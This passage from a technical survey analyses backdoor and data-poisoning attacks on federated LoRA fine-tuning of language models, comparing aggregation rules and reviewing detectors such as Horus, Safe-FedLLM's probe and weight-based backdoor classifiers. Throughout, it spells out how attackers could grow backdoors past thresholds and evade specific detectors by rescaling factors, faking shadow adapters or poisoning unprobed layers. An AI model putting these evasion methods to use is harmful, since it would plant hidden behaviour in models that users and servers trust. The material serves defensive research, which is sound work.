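Real training doesn't satisfy these assumptions, since directions rotate and change order. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric rate can fail to hold when directions are reordered, and that stronger training on the larger clients can offset the dilution.

Their measurements nevertheless show an almost complete collapse. They trained an image classifier for 100 rounds with 100 clients of ranks from 8 to 64, using ten clients per round. Under FlexLoRA, only about 0.001% of the energy lay beyond the first eight directions. ECLoRA, a related method, had 99.9986% of its energy in the first eight directions and 0.0012% in directions 9 to 16, even though about four in five clients had a rank of at least 16. Energy makes the collapse look somewhat more extreme than it is because it squares the strengths, so 0.001% of the energy corresponds to about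 0.3% of the update's norm.

### Does the collapse starve an attacker?

The collapse weakens an attack that stays among the weaker directions. Return to the ten-client example under FlexLoRA, and suppose the attacker sends a backdoor of strength $s$ in every round. The other rank-16 client returns whatever it received of the backdoor, and the rank-4 clients return none of it. The backdoor's global strength $x$ then follows

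$$x_{t+1}=0.1s+0.1x_t,$$

and settles at about $0.11s$. If the attacker starts behaving honestly, both rank-16 clients return what they received of the backdoor, and it shrinks to a fifth of its strength in each round.

But FlexLoRA sorts directions by strength alone, so the attacker can move its backdoor out of the weaker directions by making it stronger. Once $0.11s$ exceeds the fourth-largest honest singular value, the rank-4 clients receive the backdoor too. If they return it unchanged, the equation becomes $x_{t+1}=0.1s+0.9x_t$, and the backdoor grows towards its full strength $s$. Under rank collapse, the attacker therefore has to cross a strength threshold, but a high rank doesn't help it do so, because even a rank-1 upload can carry one strong direction. A larger adapter still helps hide a backdoor among honest-looking directions.

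The collapse also makes it easier to send a backdoor to the higher-rank clients. When the honest directions beyond the fourth have almost no strength, even a weak backdoor can become the fifth-strongest direction, and both rank-16 clients will receive it.

A server could exploit the collapse by cutting the final global update down to the smallest client rank. In the image experiment, FlexLoRA's accuracy was 83.82% with either the first eight directions or all 64. Discarding the other 56 would not reduce accuracy for honest clients and would remove any backdoor confined to those directions.

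raFLoRA restores the energy of the weaker directions by averaging each group of slots over the clients that have it. It performed better than FlexLoRA in the image experiment, but only slightly better on the mathematics problems, with 59.06% against 58.43% for the larger Llama model. It also makes the cheap cut expensive: keeping only the first eight directions lowered raFLoRA's accuracy from 87.14% to 83.07%.

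raFLoRA restores a high-rank attacker's influence. In the ten-client example, the backdoor now follows $x_{t+1}=0.5s+0.5x_t$ and approaches $s$ without crossing any threshold. If the attacker then leaves the federation, the remaining rank-16 client is the only one with slots 5 to 16 and may keep returning the backdoor at full strength. When no client with a given group of slots takes part in a round, raFLoRA keeps the previous version of that group. Wu and colleagues added this rule to preserve honest training, but it also preserves a backdoor.

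Even in a large federation, an attacker can be the only client in a round contributing to a group of slots. With 100 clients, 20 at each of the five ranks, and ten clients selected per round, a selected rank-64 attacker has about a 13% chance of being the only rank-64 client in that round, in which case it alone determines slots 49 to 64.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that groups with a single contributor are more sensitive to noisy updates, and suggest pulling such groups towards their previous values or giving unreliable clients less weight. In one robustness test, they added noise to the rank-8 clients' data, and raFLoRA outperformed FlexLoRA at every noise level. This test provides little evidence about malicious high-rank clients, because rank-8 clients have no influence on the slots that raFLoRA strengthens. Adding the same noise to the rank-64 clients' data would be a more demanding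 test.

Wu and colleagues tested an alternative that keeps FlexLoRA's average and, after the decomposition, divides the strength of direction $i$ by the share of clients whose rank is at least $i$. This raised accuracy from 84.21% to 86.73%, slightly below raFLoRA's. In the ten-client example, the server would multiply the strength of the fifth to sixteenth directions by five, including any backdoor among them, even one sent by a rank-1 client.

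### Comparing uploads of different shapes

Unequal ranks make it harder for the server to compare clients with one another, as many of its checks do. The server can't compute a distance or a cosine similarity between a 4-row $A$ and a 16-row $A$. It can pad the smaller one with zeros, but then an honest client looks unusual just because it has a higher rank. If every row has length 1, the twelve extra rows put a rank-16 client at least $\sqrt{12}\approx3.5$ away from every rank-4 client, even when their first four rows are identical.

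Robust aggregators work poorly with this padding. With ten clients and one assumed attacker, Krum scores each upload by its distance to its seven nearest neighbours. Every rank-4 client has seven others of the same rank, so Krum will almost certainly choose one of those and discard both rank-16 uploads. In slots 5 to 16, eight of the ten values are padding, so the coordinate-wise median is zero, as is a trimmed mean that drops the two largest and two smallest values. All three rules block an attack in the upper slots, but they also discard everything the honest rank-16 client learned there.

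Comparing only the clients that have a given slot doesn't solve the problem, because slots 5 to 16 each have two contributors. If the two disagree, the server can't use a majority to identify the malicious one. Krum's guarantee would require at least five clients to tolerate one attacker.

The products have the same shape at every rank, and the server can compare them without writing them out in full:

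$$\langle B_iA_i,\,B_jA_j\rangle=\mathrm{tr}\big[(B_i^\top B_j)(A_jA_i^\top)\big].$$

For a rank-4 and a rank-16 client, the two matrices in parentheses are only 4 by 16 and 16 by 4. This comparison suits FlexLoRA, which averages the products. Under RBLA, it misses the attacker that moves a backdoor from slot 1 to slot 16, because the move raises the backdoor's weight 25-fold without changing the product. A server that uses RBLA should therefore apply the slot weights to each client's factors before comparing their products. It also has to check the factors themselves for attacks through the cross terms.

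## Attack experiments on federated LoRA

The algebra gives the weight of a malicious upload in the aggregate, but finding out how a language model behaves with that upload in it takes experiments with real training. Researchers have run few of these on federated LoRA. The experiment most directly aimed at an aggregation rule tests Gradient Assembly Poisoning (GAP), an attack on separate averaging that Dong and colleagues published in January 2026.

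### Gradient Assembly Poisoning

The attackers in GAP first choose a harmful adapter. In every round, they upload factors that pull the global adapter slightly towards it, while keeping $A$ and $B$ each within the range of honest clients' factors. They aim to bring the global adapter close to the harmful one over dozens of rounds without any single upload looking unusual.

Dong and colleagues ran FedIT with ten clients, all taking part in every round. Two were malicious and did not communicate with each other. The clients fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, ChatGLM-6B and the much smaller GPT-2 on Dolly-15k, a public set of 15,000 instructions with answers. The harmful answers did not depend on a trigger, so this was not a backdoor attack.

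The team sorted the models' answers to held-out questions by how wrong they were. The table compares training with and without the two attackers. It also gives perplexity and BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The "Either" column is the sum of the two columns before it.

| Model | Nonfunctional answers (%) | Explicitly poisoned answers (%) | Either (%) | BLEU | Perplexity |
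|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.93 → 2.85 | 1.43 → 6.55 | 8.36 → 9.40 | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.18 → 2.20 | 0.39 → 3.66 | 5.57 → 5.86 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 4.33 → 0.33 | 3.13 → 5.13 | 7.46 → 5.46 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 6.93 → 1.68 | 0.32 → 5.60 | 7.25 → 7.28 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.13 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.13 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 |

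Poisoned answers became more common in all five models. A tenth of Dolly-15k is 1,500 questions, so on LLaMA-7B they rose from about 21 to about 98, which is too large an increase for the choice of questions to explain. The increase could still vary between training runs, and the tables don't show by how much.

Nonfunctional answers became rarer at the same time, and in the 13B model and ChatGLM-6B the two changes almost cancel out. The attack may have replaced broken answers with fluent malicious ones, or some borderline answers may simply have moved from one category to the other. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop in the largest model to redundant pathways that absorb the disturbance. They report the drop as 51.2%, but a fall from 4.33% to 0.33% is 92%.

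### Figures that do not match

Other numbers in the paper don't match its tables. Dong and colleagues write that BLEU fell from 0.83 to 0.71 on LLaMA-13B, which gives their headline figure of a 14.5% reduction. In their table, BLEU on that model rises from 0.77 to 0.83. The table gives 0.83 as the score for LLaMA-13B under attack and 0.71 as the score for LLaMA-7B under attack. If Dong and colleagues meant LLaMA-7B, the correct reduction is 11%, from 0.80 to 0.71. The largest reduction in the table is 25%, on ChatGLM-6B.

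The paper also reports that short, truncated answers from ChatGLM-6B became 63.1% more common, but in the table they fall from 4.60% to 2.60%. It says 83.3% of the tested models got significantly worse, which would be five out of six, but it tested only five.

The abstract claims an increase of over 800% in factual and grammatical errors. This figure comes from LLaMA-7B's answers on geography and engineering, one of the five topics, where the measured error rate rose from 0.81% to 7.56%, or by 833%. If the test questions were spread evenly over the topics, that would be a rise from two or three answers with errors to about 23. LLaMA-13B's rate on the same topic rose from 0.25% to 3.79%, a relative increase of more than 1,400% but only about half as many percentage points. Grammar errors rose by at most 240%.

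Dong and colleagues also stress that 92.6% of answers kept their full length (ten words or more) under attack. Without the attack, the average over the five models was 91.6%, so answer length barely distinguishes attacked models from clean ones. Perplexity doubled on two of the LLaMA models and more than tripled on ChatGLM-6B, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that the attack preserves surface fluency. A server that tracked perplexity on its own test questions might have detected a problem without inspecting the LoRA factors.

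None of this overturns the main finding that two clients out of ten raised the share of poisoned answers. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and I would trust the table over the abstract.

### What the detectors missed

Dong and colleagues ran three standard detectors on the uploads. A norm threshold caught none of the malicious clients and raised no false alarms. FoolsGold caught 1.2% and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the honest ones. Spectral signatures caught none and wrongly flagged 13.65% of the honest clients, or about one of the eight honest clients in each round.

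Spectral signatures caught none of the malicious clients, which is worse than chance. Flagging clients at random at the same rate would have caught 13.65% of the malicious ones too. The malicious uploads must therefore have looked more typical than the honest ones, much like those of the attacker in Blanchard and colleagues' example, who sends exactly the mean. Uploads that are always unusually close to the average might be a warning sign, though an honest client with very ordinary data would also produce them.

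Dong and colleagues propose, but did not test, a defence that checks the product as well as the factors. They expect it to make LoRA somewhat less efficient, but the server can compute the product's norm from small $r$ by $r$ matrices, as in clipping. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, this takes about 2 million multiplications, instead of the 268 million needed to form the full product.

Whether the check would work is less clear. Write the malicious factors as honest ones plus small deviations, $B+\Delta B$ and $A+\Delta A$. Their product differs from the honest product by

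$$\Delta B\,A+B\,\Delta A+\Delta B\,\Delta A,$$

which is also small if both deviations are small. GAP keeps the factors close to honest ones, so the product may look about as ordinary as they do. A product check would certainly catch two normal-looking factors with an extreme product, but the experiment does not show that GAP's uploads were of that kind.

### Did the attack need separate averaging?

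Dong and colleagues attribute GAP's success to FedIT's averaging, particularly the cross terms it produces. With two malicious clients out of ten, each averaged factor is 80% honest and 20% malicious. The product is then 64% honest, 32% cross terms and 4% malicious $B$ times malicious $A$, so in a single round the cross terms do account for most of the attackers' influence.

Over many rounds this matters much less. GAP steers each factor towards its own target, and once both averages are near their targets, their product is near the harmful adapter, regardless of which terms moved it there. Repeating the earlier calculation with two persistent attackers instead of one gives the harmful product a share of 80% after ten rounds under separate averaging and 89% under product averaging. GAP moves more slowly than that and honest clients counteract it, but by this reasoning a patient attacker doesn't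 need separate averaging.

Editing the LoRA factors made Dong and colleagues' attack faster but was not necessary for it to succeed. In their baseline, malicious clients trained normally on poisoned data without editing any factors, and the attack still reached the target success rate. It took 82 rounds instead of 42 on LLaMA-13B, and 75 instead of 33 on ChatGLM-6B.

Measuring what the cross terms contribute would require rerunning GAP with a server that averages products. The paper does not test this, nor does it test GAP with a frozen factor or with stacking. Freezing $A$ would let the server check exactly what it applies, but it would not stop a slow drift in $B$, because each step could still look like an honest client's update.

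The number of attackers may matter more than any of this. *FedGraph* (2026) tested BadNets, a backdoor attack that puts a fixed trigger into training examples, on federated fine-tuning of language models. Under FedAvg, the attack success rate was 13% with one malicious client, 15% with two and 73% with three. The false-alarm rates are consistent with ten clients in total. The success rate was far from proportional to the number of attackers, so a small difference in the weight that two aggregation rules give malicious updates could decide whether a backdoor works. However, the test compared FedAvg with a graph-based defence, not different ways of combining $A$ and $B$.

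### Poisoned data with and without LoRA

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning when a single trainer, rather than a federation, uses poisoned data. They conclude that LoRA resists backdoors better but is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which aims to make the model worse in general. The results of their experiments, which varied the share of poisoned examples, are consistent with both conclusions.

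The theory rests on the neural tangent kernel, a number for each pair of training examples that describes how much a training step on one changes the model's output on the other. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the inputs that two examples produce at some layer, and suppose that all earlier layers train in the same way under both methods. The layer then contributes

$$z^\top z'\ \text{ under full fine-tuning}\qquad\text{and}\qquad z^\top A^\top A\,z'\ \text{ under LoRA}.$$

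The usual software draws each entry of $A$ with variance $1/(3k)$, where $k$ is the number of columns. At a low rank, $A^\top A$ then has $r$ eigenvalues of about 1/3, and the rest are zero. LoRA therefore learns about a third as fast as full fine-tuning in $r$ input directions, and this layer learns nothing in the others. A higher learning rate can make up for the slower learning but can't restore the missing directions. LoRA matches full fine-tuning only if the rank is full and the variance is $1/k$, which is why Liang and colleagues identify rank and initial variance as the settings that determine LoRA's robustness.

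A model with fewer directions to learn in fits a simpler function. Liang and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to plant a backdoor, because the model has less capacity to learn a special response to a few triggered examples. The same simplicity hurts under untargeted poisoning, where the model may not be flexible enough to fit the clean examples despite the poisoned ones.

The formula contains only the gradient of $B$. This is accurate at the start of training, when $B$ is zero and so $A$ has no gradient. The theory assumes the kernel stays constant afterwards. In effect, the formula describes an adapter whose $A$ is never updated, so it should fit FFA-LoRA better than ordinary LoRA.

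### From one trainer to many clients

In one special case, the single-trainer result carries over exactly. Suppose every client takes one plain gradient step per round on all its data, and the server weights clients by their number of examples. Averaging the new $B$ matrices gives

$$\sum_ip_i\big(B-\eta\nabla_BL_i\big)=B-\eta\nabla_B\sum_ip_iL_i,$$

where $L_i$ is client $i$'s loss. This is the step that a single trainer would take on the pooled data. The same holds for $A$, so FedIT and FFA-LoRA both behave like one trainer with all the examples. If one of ten equal clients poisons its entire dataset, that is equivalent to poisoning 10% of the pool.

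Real clients take many local steps, and each one loosens the equivalence with training on pooled data. A malicious client can fit its poisoned data closely before other clients' examples counteract it. This would not happen if a single trainer shuffled all the data together.

The result is also little evidence about clients that write their own factors, because LoRA's resistance to backdoors comes from how gradient descent moves through the available directions, and an attacker who computes $B$ directly can skip the training. A server that freezes $A$ could initialize it with a smaller variance to slow the learning of a backdoor, but an attacker could compensate with a proportionally larger $B$.

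Designs that keep restarting the adapter probably lose some of the protection. FLoRA and SPRA-LoRA draw a new random $A$ every round, so their merged updates come closer to full fine-tuning over time. If the theory of Liang and colleagues is right, these designs should become easier to backdoor and harder to damage in general, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Rank in federated attacks

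Some federated experiments suggest the same effect of rank, but none is conclusive. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a malicious server plants a backdoor in question-answering models. Planting it was noticeably harder with LoRA at rank 512 than at rank 1024 or with full fine-tuning, especially for LLaMA-3.1-8B. However, both ranks are far above the usual 4 to 64, and a malicious server has powers that a client lacks.

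*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) tested different LoRA ranks under LIE, an attack that hides small changes within the normal variation between clients. Accuracy rose by 2.42% from rank 4 to rank 8 and by another 0.35% at rank 16, then fell at higher ranks. The paper attributes the fall to higher ranks giving attackers more directions in which to hide. But it also notes that a high rank makes honest clients with different data agree less, and that alone could lower accuracy.

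GAP's results have a similar problem. Dong and colleagues found that poisoned answers increased least on the largest LLaMA model, by 2.0 percentage points compared with 5.1 on the smallest. They attribute this to the redundancy of large models. However, they trained the 33B model at rank 8 and all the others at rank 16, and they state that a higher rank makes the attack more effective. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of rank.

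### A frozen factor with malicious clients

At least one paper tests a frozen-factor scheme against attackers, though on images instead of text. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes vision transformers with LoRA-FA, which freezes $A$ and trains $B$. Its main goal is adversarial robustness, meaning that the finished classifier should still recognise an image after someone has slightly changed its pixels to fool it. Clients share their adapters but keep their own final classification layers.

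The federation has 15 clients, of which 5 to 15% (one or two) are malicious. These clients either flip the labels in their training data or send harmful updates using MPAF, an existing model-poisoning attack. Qi and colleagues compare Lorica with Sylva, their earlier system, which trains both factors. Sylva has no defence against malicious clients, so they added median or trimmed-mean aggregation to it. Lorica was more accurate than Sylva on both ordinary and altered images from CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two datasets of everyday images, and the gap widened as the share of malicious clients grew.

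This result cannot be credited to the frozen factor, because Lorica also has a different loss function and aggregation rule. The aggregation rule uses a ball tree (a data structure for finding nearest neighbours) and is meant to reduce the influence of malicious uploads. Lorica also scored higher than Sylva on CIFAR-10 before any attacker joined, with 60.8% against 59.0% on ordinary images and 57.5% against 55.0% on images altered with a standard attack.

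Freezing $A$ could still have helped indirectly, because a neighbour-based rule works better when distances between $B$ matrices match distances between the updates. Running Lorica's aggregation rule once with $A$ frozen and once with both factors trained would test this.

They did compare LoRA-FA, which freezes $A$, with ordinary LoRA for a single trainer without attackers. Across the three vision transformers, accuracy on altered images ranged from 1.7 points lower to 1.0 points higher with LoRA-FA than with ordinary LoRA, so freezing $A$ loses little accuracy on this task.

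Keeping the classification layers private may also have weakened the label-flipping attack. A malicious client's wrong labels most directly affect its own classification layer, which never leaves the client. Other clients receive only the effect on the shared adapter, much as clients in FedSA-LoRA are exposed only through $A$. Clients that shared all the trained parts of a language model would not have this protection.

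### An attack on fairness

An attacker may also want the model to treat one group of people worse than another. Damle, Rokvic and colleagues (2025) use low-rank adapters to build such an attack in *LoRA-FL*. They report that 10 to 20% of clients can worsen two common fairness measures by over 40% on three standard datasets (Adult, Bank and Dutch) without reducing accuracy. One measure, demographic parity, compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, and the other compares the model's errors between groups. The attack also gets past standard defences by keeping its updates close to honest ones.

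This result shows that limiting rank is a poor defence. It is not evidence about averaging $A$ and $B$ separately, because LoRA is the attacker's tool here. This kind of harm is easier to detect than a backdoor, because a server with test data labelled by group can measure the disparity directly.

### Noisy labels

Many more clients have wrong labels by accident than on purpose. *Towards Robust Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Federated Learning* (Fang and Ye, 2025) argues that LoRA makes federated models more vulnerable to such errors, particularly when clients differ from one another. In their method, RFedLR, each client identifies the parameters that are sensitive to noise and updates them selectively. The server then weights the LoRA updates by their importance and stability. Fang and Ye report that RFedLR is more accurate than existing methods on noisy federated data.

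*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a single trainer. According to its theory, a low rank limits how many wrong labels an adapter can memorise, and the adapter learns the clean patterns before it memorises noise. The two findings may be compatible, since RFedLR also addresses the errors that aggregation adds, which a single trainer doesn't have. The conflict with Liang and colleagues is more direct, because both papers concern a single trainer. Random errors partly cancel out, while an attacker can choose errors that all push the same way. This might explain why a low rank would help against noise but hurt under untargeted poisoning.

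For the same reason, a method that copes with noise may fail against an attacker. RFedLR gives more weight to stable updates, and GAP's uploads might well count as stable because they move steadily in one direction and stay within honest bounds. Fang and Ye designed RFedLR for honest clients with bad data, so their results can't show whether it resists attackers. *Decoupled Low-Rank Adaptation for Robust Federated Fine-Tuning* reports that different parts of an adapter react differently to noisy labels, so they might also react differently to deliberate poisoning.

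### One attack, several designs

Searches of arXiv in October 2026 found no study that runs the same attack against several ways of aggregating LoRA adapters. Comparing the existing results can't isolate the effect of aggregation, because the experiments differ in other ways too. GAP measures poisoned text from FedIT with two malicious clients out of ten, and Lorica measures image accuracy with one or two out of fifteen, so any difference between their results could come from the task, the model or the attack.

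The simplest way to compare aggregation rules would be with poisoned data. One or more clients would train normally on the same poisoned examples while the server used separate averaging, a frozen $A$, stacking or product averaging. The attack would stay the same for each rule, but the learning rate would need separate tuning because a frozen $A$ usually needs a higher one. A badly tuned system could look secure only because it learns neither the honest task nor the backdoor.

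Edited uploads are harder to compare fairly, because an upload built for one aggregation rule may be useless or impossible under another. A fair experiment would have to test each design against the best attack its rules allow, with the same limit on how far an upload may depart from honest ones. It should also continue for many rounds after the attackers leave, to measure how long the damage lasts under each design.

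## Which factor shows the anomaly

A server that receives both factors from every client can inspect A, B or their product. Researchers disagree about which factor to use. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* scores clients on A and finds B too volatile, while *Safe-FedLLM* classifies clients by the changes in their B matrices and catches nearly all the malicious ones. The detectors work differently and the experiments have little in common, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Neither paper tests an attacker who knows which factor the server inspects.

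### A score on A

Horus, the detector that scores A, needs no labelled examples of attacks. In its experiments, ten clients trained convolutional and recurrent image classifiers. They shared only the rank-8 adapters they had added to the first layer and the classification layer. Training ran for 200 rounds, and from round 20 onward two clients attacked in every round, either by flipping labels or by using one of five methods to craft harmful uploads.

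The server computes the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_8$ of each client's A. Let $R$ be the share of the five largest in their sum, and let $H=-\sum_s q_s\log q_s$ with $q_s=\sigma_s/\sum_t\sigma_t$. $H$ is the spectral entropy, which is highest when all the singular values are equal. The client's score is

$$S=\lambda\,|R-\bar R|+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{|H-\bar H|}{s_H},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\bar H$ are the round's averages over all clients, $s_H$ is the standard deviation of the entropy, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. A client scores high if its A is unusually concentrated or unusually spread out.

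The first evidence for scoring A is an illustration with one honest and two malicious clients. In the A matrices, $R$ stayed above 90% and was always lower for both malicious clients than for the honest one. In the B matrices, the values fluctuated and sometimes overlapped. A comparison under one attack on CIFAR-10 is better evidence. The global model reached 48.4% accuracy when the server scored A, 37.6% when it scored B and 39.8% when it scored both.

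*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* attributes the poor result for B to false alarms that remove too many honest clients. That explanation doesn't fit the paper's suggested cut-off, which discards clients above the 95th percentile of the round's scores. With ten clients, this removes one client per round whichever factor the server scores, so scoring B can make the server remove the wrong client but not more clients. The cut-off also means that Horus catches at most one of the two attackers in any round and discards an honest client whenever nobody attacks.

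The paper reports accuracy but no detection or false-alarm rates. Horus had the highest accuracy of nine methods in 49 of 54 settings, and on CIFAR-10 it beat the best competitor by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Some of its accuracy comes from another part of the method, which weights each remaining client by how closely the leading singular direction of its factor matches the previous global one. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points without these weights.

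One of the six attacks adapts to an aggregation rule that the attacker knows, but the paper describes no attack built against the Horus score. The algebra suggests that such an attack would be easy:

- The score and the weights depend only on ratios and directions, so multiplying A by 0.01 and B by 100 changes neither. Horus averages A and B separately, which makes this the upload $(100,0.01)$ from the earlier ten-client example. A norm limit on each factor would stop it.
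- Reversing the signs of both factors also changes nothing, because the weights use absolute values.
- The attacker can return A exactly as the server broadcast it and put the whole attack into B, as it must under FFA-LoRA anyway.

### A probe on B

*Safe-FedLLM* tests Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 adapters. Ten clients held 500 examples each, and the server sampled three clients per round for 100 rounds. Between 20% and 50% of the clients were malicious. They trained normally, but on harmful instructions and answers, so the attack was data poisoning without a trigger.

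Before the federation starts, the server simulates honest and malicious clients and records how B changes in the first transformer layer. It scales each change to length 1 and trains a probe, a linear classifier fitted by logistic regression, to tell the two groups apart. During federated training, the probe estimates the probability that each update is malicious, and the server flags any update whose probability is above 0.8. The three versions apply the probe to different B matrices. The table gives the results for Llama3.1-8B as ranges across four dataset combinations and four shares of malicious clients.

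| Version | What the probe classifies | Malicious updates caught (%) | Honest updates flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Level | B after each of ten local steps | 97.1–100 | 4.8–18.3 |
| Client-Level | B at the end of the round | 100 | 2.5–17.2 |
| Shadow-Level | B of an extra adapter, trained only for the check | 99.4–100 | 0–0.6 |

These percentages are consistent with counts from only 60 client updates, or three clients per round for 20 rounds. For example, Client-Level's 13% false-alarm rate with 20% malicious clients is 6 out of 46. The honest updates came from no more than eight clients, so Shadow-Level's near-zero false-alarm rate is weak evidence that the probe would rarely flag honest updates trained on more varied data.

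The server lowers a flagged client's weight instead of excluding the client, so false alarms do less harm. In Shadow-Level, it multiplies the weight by $(1-\rho)^7$, where $\rho$ is the share of the client's steps that were flagged. An honest client with one flagged step out of ten still loses about half its weight.

Detection protected the global model. With 30% malicious clients, the share of harmful requests that Llama3.1-8B handled safely, according to a pattern-matching test, fell from 90.8% to 51.7% under FedAvg. Shadow-Level raised it to 91.9%. On Qwen2.5-7B with the same datasets, Shadow-Level reached 97.9%, but Step-Level and Client-Level reached about 70%, below the 80.6% that DnC, an existing spectral filter, achieved.

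Shadow-Level is the most accurate version and also the easiest to cheat. The client trains the extra adapter, and the server never adds it to the model, so a malicious client could train that adapter on harmless data and upload a poisoned main adapter. Step-Level also relies on the client to report its intermediate B matrices truthfully. Client-Level avoids this problem because it classifies the same B matrix that the server averages.

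Knowing the probe would help an attacker against Client-Level too. The probe covers only the first of Llama3.1-8B's 32 layers, so a client could train that layer on harmless data and poison the other 31. A client could also behave honestly until round 20, when Step-Level and Client-Level stop updating the clients' trust because the probe becomes less precise as the global model changes. It would then keep its good rating for the remaining 80 rounds. *Safe-FedLLM* tests neither strategy.

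The probe also requires clients to start from the same random A as the simulation. B's gradient, $GA^\top$, depends on A, so two clients with identical data but different A matrices send different changes in B. A probe trained with one A may therefore not recognise the pattern that another produces.

### Why the studies can disagree

The following reconciliation is inference. Neither paper runs the other's detector, and *Safe-FedLLM* does not train a probe on A for comparison.

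A detector with labels can use a volatile factor that a detector without labels cannot, so B can be too volatile for Horus and still be highly informative for the probe. Suppose honest clients' B matrices vary by 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, while malicious ones are shifted by 1 in the second direction. An outlier score based on total distance would miss the shift, because honest clients are often ten times as far apart. A classifier trained on labelled examples can ignore the first direction and use the second, where the shift is ten times the normal variation.

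The experiments also differ in when they measure the factors. After a fresh start, only B changes in the first step, and A may have changed little from its initial values even after ten steps. *Safe-FedLLM* uses a version of Adam, which moves each entry by roughly the learning rate (here 0.00005) per step, so an entry moves by at most about 0.0005 in ten steps. With the usual initialisation, the entries of A start at a size of around 0.009 for a matrix with 4096 columns, so A has changed by about 5%, whereas everything in B comes from the client's data.

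Horus's clients had trained for ten epochs before the federation began, so their A matrices had time to change. The top five of the eight singular values made up over 90% of the sum, which suggests that these matrices had moved far from their random start. In a wide random matrix, the share would be close to 62.5%, which is what eight equal values would give. In language models, A often stays close to its initial value, and its spectrum might then contain little information about the client. The Horus score would still flag a client, because it divides the entropy by its spread among the clients, however small that spread is.

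Finally, the attacks differ. Most of those against Horus are crafted uploads meant to ruin an image classifier, while the language-model clients train normally on bad data. Running both detectors on both factors of the same uploads would show how much each difference matters.

### Matching the detector to the design

The aggregation design determines which factors the server receives and whether it can compare them between clients.

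| Design | Inspecting A | Inspecting B | Inspecting the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averaging | Possible | Possible | Possible, but misses attacks through cross terms |
| A frozen (FFA-LoRA) | Useless, as all clients have the same A | Possible | Little or no gain over B |
| Alternating rounds (RoLoRA) | Only when clients train A | Only when clients train B | Possible |
| Only A shared (FedSA-LoRA) | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
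| Stacking with a new random A per client | Mostly compares random draws | Misleading, as B depends on A | Possible |

With A frozen, every client has the same entropy and the standard deviation $s_H$ is zero, so Horus cannot compute its score. A probe on B suits this design because a fixed A removes the problem with the random start. FedSA-LoRA needs a detector that works on A instead, since B stays on the client. That choice is based on the view that A is general and B is client-specific, which agrees with Horus's finding that honest clients differ more in B.

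FLoRA's restarts cause the same difficulty as SPRA-LoRA's. If each client draws its own random A matrix, even two honest clients with identical data will send A matrices that are almost perpendicular. A shared seed again makes the factors comparable, though A will have changed only a little from its starting value by the time the clients upload it.

Horus can compare layers of different widths, but it assumes that all clients use the same rank. The highest possible entropy at rank $r$ is $\log r$, which is 1.39 at rank 4 and 2.77 at rank 16. If clients use different ranks, an honest client could therefore score as an outlier just because of its rank.

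### Evidence from the product

Inspecting the product removes the problem of refactoring freedom, since refactoring an adapter doesn't change its product. It also addresses the problem Dong and colleagues describe, in which a single client sends two factors that look harmless but have a harmful product.

The most direct evidence comes from adapters downloaded from public repositories. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The backdoored adapters responded to either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and between 1% and 5% of their training examples contained the trigger.

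The detector computes five numbers from the product for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer: the largest singular value, its share of the sum of singular values, the norm, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis, which measures how heavy-tailed the matrix entries are. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter from these 20 numbers. For each model, the team calibrated the detector on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 of each. The detector classified every test adapter correctly.

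The size of the update, measured by its norm, was a poor indicator of poisoning when used alone, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61 depending on the model. AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random poisoned adapter above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance. The measures of concentration and shape did better, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.98. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues attribute this to simple trigger-to-response rules that dominate the update. In one test on Llama, they translated the strongest output direction into vocabulary tokens. At 5% poisoning, a token from the malicious response "HACKED" ranked about fifth on average, but at 1% it was usually missing from the top twenty.

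*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, but it uses simple norm statistics of the products, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Norms may have worked better there because the statistics covered 196 weight matrices instead of four, or because the benign adapters were more alike. The study also considers the ratio of B's norm to A's, which would be unreliable against an attacker who knows about it, because rescaling the factors can set the ratio to any value.

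A detector that flags none of 50 benign adapters could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. With ten honest uploads per round, a 6% rate would produce a false alarm in almost half of all rounds. Federated uploads may also be harder to classify than finished adapters, because most of each upload is the broadcast that every client received. The server would have to subtract the broadcast first and calibrate the detector on changes from a single round.

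The best layer to examine is also unclear. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured how well poisoned and benign adapters separate in several ways and combined the results into a score from 0 to 1. The score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21, whereas the probe on B uses only the first layer. A fixed response to a trigger and a general willingness to give harmful answers may well show up in different layers. The default adapters also changed only layer 21, so a backdoor spread over many layers could leave a weaker trace in each. The team acknowledges that an attacker who knows the detector could spread the update more evenly, but did not test this.

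### The cost of checking products

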